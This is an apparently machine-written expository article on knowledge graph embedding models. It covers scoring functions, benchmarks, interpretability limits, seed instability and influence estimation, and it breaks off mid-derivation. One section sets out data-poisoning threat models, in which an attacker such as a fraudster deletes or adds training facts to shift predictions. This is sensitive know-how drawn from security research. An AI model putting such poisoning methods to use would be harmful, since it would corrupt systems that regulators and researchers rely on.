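# Interpreting Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Where Security Matters

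## How knowledge graph embedding models work and where they face attackers

A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the triple (Sam, allied_with, Joe) records that Sam is an ally of Joe. Subjects and objects are called entities. They may be people, bank accounts, proteins or words, and the same entity can be the subject of one triple and the object of another. In a drawing of the graph, each entity is a point and each triple is a labelled arrow from subject to object. *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Bhardwaj, 2022) lists Google, Microsoft, Facebook, LinkedIn, Amazon and eBay among the companies whose search or recommendation services use such graphs.

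Most knowledge graphs have large gaps. In Freebase, an encyclopaedic graph that volunteers built on the Web, over 70% of the people have no known place of birth and over 99% have no known ethnicity (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020, *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*). Link prediction is the task of filling such gaps from the facts already in the graph. It makes the open-world assumption that a triple missing from the graph may be true or false.

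A knowledge graph embedding model performs link prediction by scoring triples. It stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every entity and every relation, and combines the three embeddings of a triple into a single score. A higher score means a more plausible triple. To answer the query (Sam, allied_with, ?), the model replaces the question mark with each entity in turn, scores the resulting triples and ranks the entities by score.

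### Scoring functions

Embedding models differ mainly in their scoring function, the formula that turns three embeddings into one score. Research on their security has concentrated on TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE. Below, s, r and o stand for the embeddings of the subject, relation and object.

TransE, which dates from 2013, treats a relation as a displacement in space:

f(s, r, o) = −‖s + r − o‖

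The model adds the relation to the subject and measures the distance from the result to the object, so a perfect score is 0. If Sam owns two accounts and both triples score perfectly, both accounts must be at the same point, Sam + owns, and the model cannot distinguish them. Symmetric relations cause a similar problem, because s + r = o and o + r = s can both hold only if r is zero and s equals o.

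DistMult multiplies instead. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, started from a more general formula in which each relation is a full matrix, and kept only the diagonal of that matrix. This leaves one number per dimension for each relation:

f(s, r, o) = Σᵢ sᵢ rᵢ oᵢ

A small case shows the working. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers (in practice they often have 100 or 200), and that Sam is (1.0, 0.5), allied_with is (0.8, 0.4) and Joe is (1.0, 0.2). The score of (Sam, allied_with, Joe) is then

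(1.0 × 0.8 × 1.0) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.80 + 0.04 = 0.84

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, here about 0.70. *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) uses this value as the model's probability that the triple is true, but it is safer to treat it as a rescaled score. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) notes that embedding models do not estimate their own uncertainty. Nothing therefore guarantees that 70% of triples with a value of 0.70 are true.

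Swapping Sam and Joe only changes the order of the factors in each product, so the score is again 0.84. DistMult therefore cannot represent direction. This does no harm for an alliance, but the model must also give (Karl, owns, Account) and (Account, owns, Karl) the same score. TransE distinguishes the two orders. With the numbers above, it gives −1.06 for Sam and Joe and −0.81 for Joe and Sam.

The fault hurts DistMult's test results less than one might expect. Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst (2017) remarked in *Knowledge Base Completion* that the model might even be considered too simple because it assumes that all relations are symmetric, yet with careful tuning it matched the best models of the time. One likely reason is that the usual test seldom exposes the problem. To answer (Karl, owns, ?), the model compares Karl's possible possessions, and a reversed triple does damage only if the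 graph also contains something that owns Karl.

ComplEx repairs the fault by changing the kind of number. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, kept the DistMult product but used complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and replaced the object embedding with its conjugate ō, in which the imaginary part changes sign:

f(s, r, o) = Re(Σᵢ sᵢ rᵢ ōᵢ)

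Re means the model keeps only the real part of the sum. For example, in one dimension, let the subject be 1 and let the relation and object both be i, the square root of −1. The score is Re(1 × i × (−i)) = 1. Swapping the subject and object gives Re(i × i × 1) = −1. A purely imaginary relation embedding always reverses the sign when they are swapped, and a purely real one gives the same score in both directions, so the same formula can represent one-way relations such as "owns" and mutual ones such as "allied_with".

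Trouillon and colleagues also built a synthetic graph of 30 entities with one fully symmetric and one fully antisymmetric relation. DistMult predicted only the symmetric relation correctly. TransE did poorly too, especially on the antisymmetric relation, even though its formula allows for direction. Evidently, training does not always produce what a model's formula can express.

ConvE puts a small neural network in front of the product. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, give its score as

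f(s, r, o) = g(vec(g([s̄; r̄] ∗ ω)) W) · o

The model reshapes the subject and relation embeddings into two rectangles of numbers (s̄ and r̄), stacks them, and slides small filters ω across the stack, much as an image-recognition network scans a picture. It then flattens the result into a list (vec), uses the matrix W to convert it to the length of an embedding, and multiplies it with the object embedding. The function g sets negative values to zero. The model was designed this way to limit its size, because a shallow model such as DistMult can gain features only by lengthening every embedding. Dettmers and colleagues calculate that DistMult with 200 numbers per embedding would need 33 GB of memory for the whole of Freebase.

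TransE is an additive model because its embeddings interact through addition and subtraction. DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE are multiplicative. The distinction matters in security research because some attack and explanation methods work on only one of the two families.

### Training and ranking

The embeddings start as random numbers, and training gradually adjusts them so that triples in the graph score higher than false ones. The graph contains no false triples, so the training program makes them by replacing the subject or object of a true triple with another entity. For example, it might turn (Sam, allied_with, Joe) into the synthetic negative (Sam, allied_with, Ann).

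This procedure assumes the graph is complete around each known fact, so once the graph lists one ally of Sam, any unlisted ally counts as false. Some of the synthetic negatives will actually be true, and they may include facts the model is later supposed to discover. Training still works because a random replacement in a sparse graph seldom produces a true fact.

A loss function measures how far the current scores are from the desired ones. Yang and colleagues used a margin loss, max{0, f(negative) − f(positive) + 1}, which is zero when the true triple scores at least 1 higher than the false one. Dettmers and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, which is −log p for a true triple and −log(1 − p) for a false one, where p is the sigmoid of the triple's score. With p at 0.70, the triple (Sam, allied_with, Joe) would have a loss of about 0.36 as a true fact and about 1.20 as a synthetic negative.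 Dettmers and colleagues also scored each subject and relation pair against all entities at once, which cut the time to evaluate ConvE on one dataset from 3.34 hours to 35 seconds.

To test a model, researchers hold back some true triples, train on the rest, and check how highly the model ranks the missing entity. Each test triple yields two ranks, one for the subject and one for the object. Raw ranking can penalize a correct answer, because a query can have several. Rossi and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's children, where ranking Malia first counts as a mistake if the test triple names Natasha. Filtered ranking, now the standard, skips any other entity that forms a triple in the dataset. The filtered rank is 1 plus the number of higher-scoring entities that are not known answers.

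Two measures summarise the ranks. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank, and Hits@k is the share of test queries whose correct entity is among the top k. For three queries with ranks 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53, Hits@1 is one third and Hits@10 is 1. Both measures emphasise the top of the list, and a fall from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers MRR far more than a fall from 50 to 100. Tied scores also need a rule. Rossi and colleagues observe that under the most lenient one, a model that gave every entity the same score would get perfect results.

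### The two benchmarks

Two datasets recur throughout research on attacks and explanations. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a lexical database of English that specialists compiled. Its triples link word senses by relations such as "has part". FB15k-237 comes from Freebase and covers general facts about subjects such as people, films and places.

WN18RR and FB15k-237 correct a serious flaw in two older datasets. Many triples in the older test sets had their inverse in the training data, so a model could, for example, answer a question about hyponyms (narrower terms) by reversing a training fact about hypernyms (broader terms). Dettmers and colleagues showed that a simple rule that only detected inverse relations matched the best models on both older datasets. They built WN18RR in response, while Toutanova and Chen had already made FB15k-237 in 2015 by removing equivalent and inverse relations.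 WN18RR is still flawed because its test set includes 212 entities that never occur in training, which makes about 6.7% of the test facts impossible to predict sensibly.

The datasets WN18RR and FB15k-237 differ sharply in density. WN18RR has 40,943 entities, 11 relations and 86,835 training triples, or roughly two triples per entity. FB15k-237 has 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 272,115 training triples, or nearly nineteen per entity. In the sparser graph, only a few facts support any one prediction, so a single change to the data can matter more.

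In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) removed the test triples with unseen entities, then trained all four models on both datasets. Their results before any attack were as follows.

| Model | Family | WN18RR: MRR | WN18RR: Hits@1 | FB15k-237: MRR | FB15k-237: Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | multiplicative | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
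| ComplEx | multiplicative | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| ConvE | multiplicative | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| TransE | additive | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

On FB15k-237, every model ranks the right entity first only about a quarter of the time, which is useful for drawing up a shortlist but a weak basis for an automatic decision. Bhardwaj and colleagues attack triples that the model ranks first. Because TransE scores only 0.02 on WN18RR, they found just 15 such triples for that combination, compared with 100 sampled for each of the others, so percentages from those attacks are less reliable.

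### When a use is security-sensitive

Attacks become a concern when outsiders can edit the sources that feed the graph, a prediction drives a costly decision, and somebody gains if that prediction is wrong. By contrast, nobody gains much from a wrong link between two word senses. Outsiders can commonly edit the sources because operators often extract knowledge graphs automatically from Web text or assemble them from user contributions. Bhardwaj's thesis argues that this makes it easy to inject false data.

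Fraud detection is the standard example. The thesis describes a financial regulator who joins accounts, owners and transactions in one graph and uses an embedding model to predict hidden ties, such as whether a bank customer, Karl, works with Joe, who is involved in illegal trade. Karl has paid money into one of Joe's accounts. He would like that payment removed from the records, or he might add payments to an innocent person's account so that the model links him to her instead. The example of Sam and Joe comes from a similar scenario in the attribution study by Bhardwaj and colleagues.

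It is less clear how much of this describes systems in operation. The thesis names Accenture, Deloitte and Bloomberg as firms that have deployed knowledge graphs for financial services, including fraud detection and risk assessment. This is evidence that the graphs are in use, but not that an embedding model decides whom to investigate. The attribution study does state that healthcare and finance use embedding models for critical decisions, citing a general survey of knowledge graphs and a post on the AstraZeneca company blog.

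In drug discovery, the graph links drugs, proteins and diseases, and a predicted link may suggest a new use for an existing drug. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021), a study of security in this field, cites one such graph made for drug repurposing against Covid-19. The thesis calls the biomedical applications "emerging". An attacker here would probably have the opposite goal to Karl's and try to make a false link look plausible, perhaps to promote a product or waste a competitor's money. Cyber threat analysis is the least documented of the three applications. The proposed use is for a model to suggest missing links between malware, software flaws and the groups that exploit them. Researchers have attacked threat-hunting and medical graphs, but these were experimental prototypes.

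### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

Security researchers use a threat model to specify an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Calling a model "vulnerable" without one means little, because an attack that succeeds with full access may fail with less.

An integrity attack makes the system err in the attacker's favour while it otherwise runs normally. An availability attack degrades the system for legitimate users, and a privacy attack extracts confidential information. Attacks may target particular predictions or be indiscriminate. Bhardwaj's thesis studies targeted integrity attacks that lower the rank of a triple that the model ranks highly, as a fraudster would want. Pezeshkpour and colleagues define both this goal and its opposite, raising the score of a false triple.

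A white-box attacker knows the scoring function and can read the learned embeddings, a black-box attacker has access to neither, and a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. Bhardwaj assumes white-box access throughout but concedes that black-box settings are more realistic. The defence of this choice is Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of computer security that a system's safety should not depend on secrecy. White-box results therefore describe a worst case, since a money launderer, for example, is unlikely to have a copy of the regulator's embeddings.

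An attacker has to change the graph before training and wait for the operator to train on it, because the models described here compute scores from stored embeddings and do not consult the graph again. This rules out evasion attacks, which are possible in many fields of machine learning and alter the input at the moment of prediction. Changing the training graph is data poisoning, and it takes the form of a deletion attack, which removes true triples, or an addition attack, which inserts false ones. The attacker can usually make very few edits. In the attribution study, the limit is one edit per target triple, and the edited triple must share an entity with the target.

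To measure the damage, the researchers train one model on the original graph and another on the edited graph, using the same settings, and compare the ranks of the target triples. The targets rank first in the original model, so their MRR starts at 1.00 and any drop is easy to see.

Formally, the attacker looks for the edited graph G′, among all graphs Φ that the budget allows, which does the most harm to the targets Z after retraining:

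maximise L_attack(Z, θ̂) over G′ in Φ, where θ̂ = arg min_θ L_train(θ, G′)

Here L_train is the ordinary training loss, θ̂ is the set of embeddings that results from training on G′, and L_attack measures the model's error on the targets. Because θ̂ depends on G′, an exact answer would require a new training run for every candidate edit. A deletion on FB15k-237 has at most some thousands of candidates. An addition has millions, because any of 14,541 entities can combine with any of 237 relations, which makes about 3.4 million possible triples around each entity of the target. An outsider can more easily add a false fact to a public source than erase a true one, but has far more possible additions to search.

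Every practical attack needs a way to estimate how much a fact matters to a prediction that takes little compute. Explaining the prediction requires the same estimate, because the fact whose removal would change the prediction most is a possible reason the model made it. In 2019, Pezeshkpour and colleagues introduced CRIAGE, a method that edits the graph both to test robustness and to find the most influential fact. In the doctoral research proposal *Towards Adversarially Robust Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Bhardwaj (2020) planned to attack the models, strengthen them, and evaluate how the strengthening affected their interpretability. In the 2022 thesis, Bhardwaj developed the attacks, presented them also as a way to understand the models, and left the strengthening to future work.

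## Why the learned vectors cannot be read directly

An analyst cannot explain a prediction in the simplest way, by reading the reason off the embeddings. The analyst could see why a model links Sam to Joe if the first number in every embedding measured wealth and the second measured criminal contacts, but the numbers have no such fixed meanings. The training loss depends on the scores, and many different sets of embeddings produce exactly the same scores.

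### Coordinates without fixed meanings

TransE scores a triple by the distance ‖s + r − o‖. Rotating every entity and relation vector by the same matrix Q gives

‖Qs + Qr − Qo‖ = ‖Q(s + r − o)‖ = ‖s + r − o‖

because a rotation preserves the length of a vector. In the earlier example, Sam is (1.0, 0.5), allied_with is (0.8, 0.4) and Joe is (1.0, 0.2), so s + r − o is (0.8, 0.7), which has a length of about 1.06. A quarter turn moves Sam to (−0.5, 1.0), allied_with to (−0.4, 0.8) and Joe to (−0.2, 1.0). The sum becomes (−0.7, 0.8), and its length is still 1.06. Every other score in the graph also stays the same, yet Sam's first number has gone from 1.0 to −0.5.

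This argument depends on the Euclidean norm, the ordinary measure of length. Bianchi, Rossiello and colleagues (2020) point out in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Explainable AI* that TransE can also use the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. Rotating (0.8, 0.7) by 45 degrees lowers its L1 length from 1.5 to about 1.13, so rotations can change the scores in this version of TransE. Scores still stay the same if the coordinates are reordered in the same way in every vector, or if the sign of one coordinate is flipped throughout. Under either norm, adding the same vector to every entity changes no score, because the addition cancels between s and o.

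DistMult leaves a different kind of freedom. An entity coordinate enters each product twice, once for the subject and once for the object, while the relation coordinate enters once. Multiplying one coordinate of every entity by c, and dividing the same coordinate of every relation by c², therefore has no effect:

(c sᵢ)(rᵢ/c²)(c oᵢ) = sᵢ rᵢ oᵢ

With c = 10 on the second coordinate, Sam becomes (1.0, 5.0), Joe becomes (1.0, 2.0) and allied_with becomes (0.8, 0.004). The score is still 0.80 + 0.04 = 0.84. Rescaling can also change which entities are close together. If Ann starts at (0.5, 0.5), Sam is 0.3 from Joe and 0.5 from Ann before the rescaling. Afterwards, Sam is 3.0 from Joe and still 0.5 from Ann, so Ann is now Sam's nearest neighbour, although the model's predictions are unchanged.

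DistMult does not allow arbitrary rotations, because mixing two coordinates would change the coordinate-by-coordinate products in its score. Its axes are therefore less arbitrary than those of TransE, but they still have no labels. In ComplEx, multiplying one coordinate of every entity by the same complex number of absolute value 1 leaves the scores unchanged, because the conjugate in the formula cancels the change. This can mix the real and imaginary parts of that coordinate without any change to the relation embeddings.

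Regularisation removes some of this freedom. It adds a penalty to the training loss, often proportional to the sum of the squared embedding numbers, which keeps them small. In the DistMult example, multiplying by 10 raises the sum of squares in the second coordinate from 0.45 to about 29. In general, if E and R are the sums of squares of one coordinate over all entities and all relations, rescaling turns the penalty into c²E + R/c⁴. This is smallest when c⁶ = 2R/E, so the penalty determines the size of c. It doesn't determine the sign, because c = −1 flips the coordinate for every entity and leaves the penalty unchanged. It also doesn't determine the orientation of TransE embeddings, since rotating all the vectors preserves their sums of squares. The sign and orientation depend on the random numbers at the start of training.

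### What a score leaves out

DistMult returns only the sum of its products, so a score of 0.84 might come from 0.80 + 0.04 or from 0.42 + 0.42, and both would rank the same. Anyone who holds the embeddings can recompute the separate terms, but in TransE even these terms depend on how the vectors are oriented. The squared distance for Sam and Joe is 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13. Rotating all the vectors by 45 degrees leaves the total unchanged but makes the terms 0.005 + 1.125, so the first coordinate's share falls from more than half of the squared distance to almost none.

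In DistMult, rescaling does not change the products, and an analyst could correctly report that the first dimension supplied 0.80 of the 0.84. That would explain little, because nobody knows what the first dimension stands for. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the vectors' components are not explainable in themselves and are hard to label in natural language.

The embeddings also do not record which facts shaped them. Sam's final embedding is its random starting point plus all the adjustments from training, and many different sequences of adjustments could add up to the same total. An investigator who asks why the model links Sam to Joe probably wants a fact such as a shared account or a common associate. Such a fact may well have moved both embeddings, but the investigator cannot recover it from their final values, so analysts have to estimate the influence of training facts by other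 means.

### Does the space hold the graph's meaning?

The arrangement of the entities might be meaningful even if single coordinates are not. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that someone who did not know what New York City was could infer it from nearby entities such as Washington D.C. Recommender systems and drug-repurposing projects rely on the same assumption, that similar entities have similar embeddings.

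In *Do Embeddings Actually Capture Knowledge Graph Semantics?*, Jain, Kalo and colleagues (2021) tested whether embeddings reveal an entity's type. They used TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, along with RESCAL, which gives each relation a full matrix, and RDF2Vec, which learns from random walks through the graph. The data came from FB15k-237 and from Yago3-10, a graph of 123,181 entities. They trained classifiers on the embeddings of 80% of the entities and tested them on the rest, at three levels of detail. The broadest level separated persons, organisations, bodies of water and products. The next divided persons into groups such as artists, politicians and scientists, and the finest divided scientists into physicists, chemists, linguists and so on.

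The classifiers did very well on the broadest classes and worse at each finer level. For types of scientist, the F1 score, which combines precision and completeness on a scale of 0 to 100, fell below 20. Clustering algorithms, which had to find the groups without labelled examples, did worse than the classifiers. SDType, a simple statistical method that infers an entity's type from its relations, was competitive with the embeddings, notably on the finest classes.

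Fine-grained types are hard to distinguish partly because of the graph itself. In Yago3-10, people of every profession have relations such as wasBornIn and isCitizenOf, while relations that would distinguish an artist from a politician are rare or missing. No method can separate physicists from chemists if the recorded facts about them look the same. But SDType used the same facts, so the embeddings seem to add little information about fine-grained types beyond what counting relations already provides.

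Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues (2023), in *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?*, looked at individual entities as well as classes. They defined the similarity of two entities as the number of statements they share, divided by the number of different statements about either. In their example, Bob and Julie both play the guitar but live in different cities and have different friends. They share one statement out of five, so their similarity is 0.2. A second version counts two-step paths. Bob's and Julie's cities are in the same country and region, and their friends work for the same company, so the similarity rises to 0.5.

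The researchers then listed each entity's nearest neighbours in the graph and in the embedding space, and compared the lists by rank-biased overlap. This measure averages the proportion of entries the lists share over the top 1, the top 2 and so on, so identical lists score 1. For the ten nearest neighbours on FB15k-237, using direct statements, TransE scored 0.18, DistMult 0.25 and ConvE 0.37. Results also varied greatly between classes. TransE scored 0.15 and ConvE 0.60 on baseball players in FB15k-237, but TransE scored 0.64 and ConvE 0.51 on Spanish municipalities in YAGO4-19K.

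Good link prediction did not guarantee a faithful neighbourhood. On YAGO4-19K, the geometric model BoxE had a higher MRR than DistMult (0.90 against 0.81) but a much lower overlap (0.15 against 0.35). Correlations between MRR and overlap ranged from slightly negative to above 0.9, depending on the model and the version of the measure, and each was calculated from only six datasets. There is also no agreed definition of similarity between entities, so a low overlap may reflect a different notion of similarity rather than the absence of one.

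A more modest test is whether a model's answers are of the right type. The relation isFatherOf needs a person as its object, so (BarackObama, isFatherOf, USA) is nonsense, but MRR penalises a country ranked above the right answer no more than a wrong person in the same position. In *Sem@K*, Hubert, Brun and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure of the same name for how well a model's top K candidates respect the types that a relation allows. They found that models trained only on the structure of the graph quickly learn these types. Some families of model learn them better than others, but a better Sem@K does not indicate a better MRR, and for most models there may be a trade-off between the two as training continues. Together with the results of Jain and colleagues, this suggests that embeddings reflect broad categories but capture finer ones inconsistently.

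### Reading the geometry of relations

Relation embeddings are more promising to read, because some of their properties survive a change of coordinates. A TransE relation vector of length zero keeps that length under any rotation, and a ComplEx relation with no imaginary part gives the same score when subject and object are swapped, however the entities' coordinates are rotated. An analyst can therefore learn something about a relation from its embedding alone.

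Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019) developed this idea into a theory in *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*. They started from an existing mathematical explanation of how the geometry of word embeddings reflects word statistics in text. They then sorted knowledge graph relations into three types and derived explicit requirements for representing each. These requirements accounted for observed properties of relation embeddings and for the relative performance of leading models. *Learning Representations of Entities and Relations* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, adds that the analysis could help turn logical rules between relations into constraints on their geometry.

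This is a more serious attempt at interpretation than putting labels on coordinates, since its predictions about the models could have turned out wrong. It depends on the premise, stated in another thesis, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022), that similar hidden structure may underlie both word embeddings and knowledge graphs, since the same words and meanings can occur in both. This is easy to accept for WordNet, whose entities are word senses, but less obvious for a graph of bank accounts and payments. The theory also concerns types of relation, so it may explain why a model represents one type better than another, but a regulator could not use it to find out why the model has linked Karl to Joe.

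### Why predicting a property does not explain a model

Researchers often try to interpret embeddings by training a second model on them. Even if a classifier can predict customers' nationality from their embeddings, the embedding model may not use nationality. Suppose that in DistMult the second coordinate perfectly separates French customers from German ones, but the embedding of the relation "owns" has a zero in that coordinate. The second product is then always zero, so the classifier can predict nationality from a coordinate that has no effect on any prediction about ownership.

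A classifier's success can also be misleading. The best evidence comes from word embeddings, not knowledge graphs. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) trained simple models to predict properties that people had assigned to words, using embeddings from the language model BERT. In one dataset of 541 nouns, where "raven" has properties such as "bird" and "animal", predictions of the real properties reached an F1 score of 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers gave each noun the same number of properties but chose them at random, the score was still 0.10. When they replaced only the categories, so that a raven might become a fruit or a building, the score fell only to 0.23. Even predicting the table of properties from itself scored no more than 0.27, so the method itself limited how high the scores could go.

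A second dataset consisted of numerical ratings, such as how strongly people associate "sun" with "bright". The researchers replaced these ratings with the difference in length between the two words. The predictions correlated with the length differences at 0.71, against 0.74 for the real ratings. The gap was wider in the share of each word's ten nearest neighbours that the predictions preserved, which was 0.56 for the real ratings and 0.30 for the length differences. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the method detects a similarity between two geometric arrangements but does not show which properties produced it.

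In *LLMs Explain't*, a follow-up from the same group, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) state that shuffled properties scored nearly as well as real ones. That is too strong, since their own figures for the nouns are 0.10 and 0.25. A safer conclusion is that a prediction score means little until it is compared with the score for shuffled labels. The same experiments on knowledge graph embeddings might give different numbers, but predicting a property would still not show that a model uses it. Jain and colleagues' classifiers could tell persons from bodies of water, for example, but this does not establish that the embedding models use the distinction when they rank candidates.

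### Retraining changes the answers

Even a correct reading of one set of embeddings would describe only that set. Training involves random choices determined by a number called the seed, and retraining on the same graph with a different seed produces different embeddings. The two sets also give different predictions, so they differ by more than a rotation or a rescaling, which would leave the predictions unchanged.

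*Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) measured the difference by training seven models with five seeds each: TransE, DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE, RotatE (which treats relations as rotations in complex space), the graph neural network R-GCN, and a Transformer. The three main datasets were WN18RR, FB15k-237 and CoDEx-S, a small extract from Wikidata with 2,034 entities. The R-GCN result for FB15k-237 is missing because the model needed too much memory.

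The models looked stable across seeds by the usual measure, MRR. DistMult scored 0.312 on FB15k-237 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and most other deviations were about as small. The main exception was RotatE on WN18RR, at 0.326 ± 0.039. But MRR does not reflect which other entities are ranked near the correct one, so the researchers also counted how many of the top ten candidates two runs had in common.

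On average, two RotatE runs shared only 4.3 of their top ten predictions on FB15k-237 and 2.3 on WN18RR. For nearly a quarter of the FB15k-237 queries, no entity appeared in the top ten of all five RotatE runs, and the five lists contained the same ten entities for just 54 of 40,932 queries. For most combinations of model and dataset, two runs agreed on the first candidate for about 60% of queries or fewer, so completing a graph with each model's top answers would add roughly 40% different facts depending on the seed.

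TransE was much more consistent. Its runs agreed on the first candidate for 80% to 100% of queries and shared nearly eight of the top ten. But for 16% of queries in one dataset, at most half of the top ten appeared in all five runs.

The RotatE figure for WN18RR probably overstates the problem. Its MRR of 0.326 is low, and the same researchers later obtained a steady 0.51 with better-tuned settings (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026, *Oracle, will I ever learn?*). In the June study, the worst settings for each model also tended to be the least stable. But poor settings do not fully explain the instability, because the best settings were not consistently more stable than middling ones.

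The embedding space also varied between runs. On average, only 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours were the same in two DistMult runs on FB15k-237. Rotating or uniformly enlarging the whole space would not change the order of distances, so the two runs arranged the entities differently. An explanation of an entity based on its neighbours would therefore be noticeably different after retraining.

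Méroué and colleagues also varied each source of randomness separately: the starting numbers, the order of the triples, the choice of synthetic negatives, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training. Each alone caused about as much instability as all of them together. With every seed fixed, training on five different graphics processors changed the results as much as changing the seeds did. An operator who rents computing power may not control which processor runs the job, and so may be unable to reproduce a model even with its code, data and seed.

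### Conflicting predictions and voting

Equally accurate models can give conflicting answers to individual questions, which statisticians call predictive multiplicity. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024) were the first to study it in this field, in *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*. They tuned a baseline version of each of six models, then retrained it with other seeds until they had about ten competing versions whose Hits@10 was at most 0.01 lower. A test query counted as conflicting if any competing version differed from the baseline on whether the correct entity ranked in the top ten. Between 8% and 39% of queries on WN18RR and FB15k-237 were conflicting.

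To reduce the conflicts, Zhu and colleagues combined several runs by voting. The best method, range voting, rescales each run's scores for a query to between −1 and 1 and adds them up. The table gives the share of conflicting queries for single runs and for voting groups of ten runs.

| Model | WN18RR: single runs | WN18RR: with voting | FB15k-237: single runs | FB15k-237: with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
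| TransE | 7.6% | 1.7% | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| RotatE | 19.5% | 5.1% | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| RESCAL | 24.8% | 8.4% | 37.5% | 9.8% |
| DistMult | 16.9% | 4.8% | 32.0% | 8.2% |
| ComplEx | 21.7% | 5.8% | 30.8% | 8.2% |
| ConvE | 22.2% | 6.8% | 34.0% | 8.5% |

Range voting removed 66% to 78% of the conflicts and slightly improved Hits@10. But counting only each run's first choice lowered Hits@10 for TransE on FB15k-237 from 0.455 to 0.155.

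On FB15k-237, TransE is the least stable model in this table, but Méroué and colleagues found it the most stable. The two studies measured different things. Two TransE runs can share eight of their top ten candidates and still disagree about whether a correct entity ranks in the top ten. A query also counts as conflicting in the table if even one competing run disagrees with the baseline, so the percentages exceed the disagreement between any two runs. For TransE on FB15k-237, no single competitor differed from the baseline on more than 14.5% of queries. Zhu and colleagues suspect that TransE is less stable here because FB15k-237 contains many symmetric relations, which TransE cannot represent. They also found more conflicts for relations with few triples in the graph, presumably because fewer facts constrain their embeddings.

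How much voting appears to help also depends on the measure. When Méroué and colleagues combined runs in groups of five and compared the full top-ten lists, voting made every model more stable but left considerable disagreement. Voting also multiplies the amount of training required, and it does not address instability in the embedding space, because it can combine rankings but not an entity's neighbours.

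Different runs of one model still resemble one another. In *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, Méroué and colleagues trained twelve link prediction methods with twenty seeds each and grouped the runs on FB15k-237 by which queries they answered correctly. Runs of the same model clustered tightly, though they did not all succeed on the same queries. Picking the best of ConvE's twenty runs for each query raised its MRR on CoDEx-S from an average of 0.45 to 0.64. The researchers take such gains as a sign that the runs capture complementary knowledge. Some of the gain must be luck, because the best of twenty noisy ranks will nearly always beat the average.

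This instability limits what an investigator can conclude from an explanation. Suppose a model ranks Joe first among Sam's likely associates, and the explanation given is a shared account. That explanation may be entirely correct for the run that produced it, but another run with the same settings might rank Joe fourth, or rank him first because of other facts. To show that DistMult in general relies on the shared account, an investigator would have to retrain the model with several seeds and find the same dependence each time.

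## Tracing a prediction to a single training fact

An analyst who cannot read the reason for a prediction off the embeddings can still ask what the model would have predicted if one fact had been missing. Suppose the graph records that Ann works with Joe, and the model stops linking Sam to Joe once the operator deletes that fact and retrains. The fact then mattered to the prediction. The influence of a training fact x on a target triple is the resulting drop in the target's score:

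influence(x) = f(target) after training on G − f(target) after training on G without x

A positive value means the fact supported the prediction, and a negative value means the fact counted against it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues use this definition in CRIAGE. The value measures a change in the prediction's score, which does not always change its rank, because retraining also changes the scores of the other candidates.

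Computing influence exactly takes one training run for every candidate fact. Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020), in *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, use the example of FB15k-237, a dataset with about 270,000 training triples, on which one training run takes about 15 minutes with one graphics processor. They estimate that explaining a single prediction would take "over 2 months", which is far too low, since 270,000 runs of 15 minutes take about 7.7 years. Testing only the facts that share an entity or relation with the target, about 5,500 per target in their sample, would still take 57 days. Practical methods therefore estimate influence from a single trained model, and researchers retrain only to check the estimates.

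### How CRIAGE estimates a deletion

CRIAGE-Remove, the part of CRIAGE that handles deletions, covers only facts with the same object as the target. For the target (Sam, allied_with, Joe), it covers (Ann, works_with, Joe) but not facts about Sam's bank accounts. The derivation starts by writing the score as z · o, where z is a vector computed from the subject and relation, and o is the object's embedding. In DistMult, z is the subject and relation embeddings multiplied coordinate by coordinate. Sam is (1.0, 0.5) and allied_with is (0.8, 0.4), so z is (0.8, 0.2). With Joe at (1.0, 0.2), the score is 0.84, as before. ConvE's score has the same form, but its neural network produces z.

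The main simplification is to assume that only the object's embedding moves when the model retrains. The deleted fact contains Joe, so it pulls directly on Joe's embedding, while its effect on Sam and allied_with is indirect. If o* is Joe's embedding after retraining, the change in score is

z · (o* − o)

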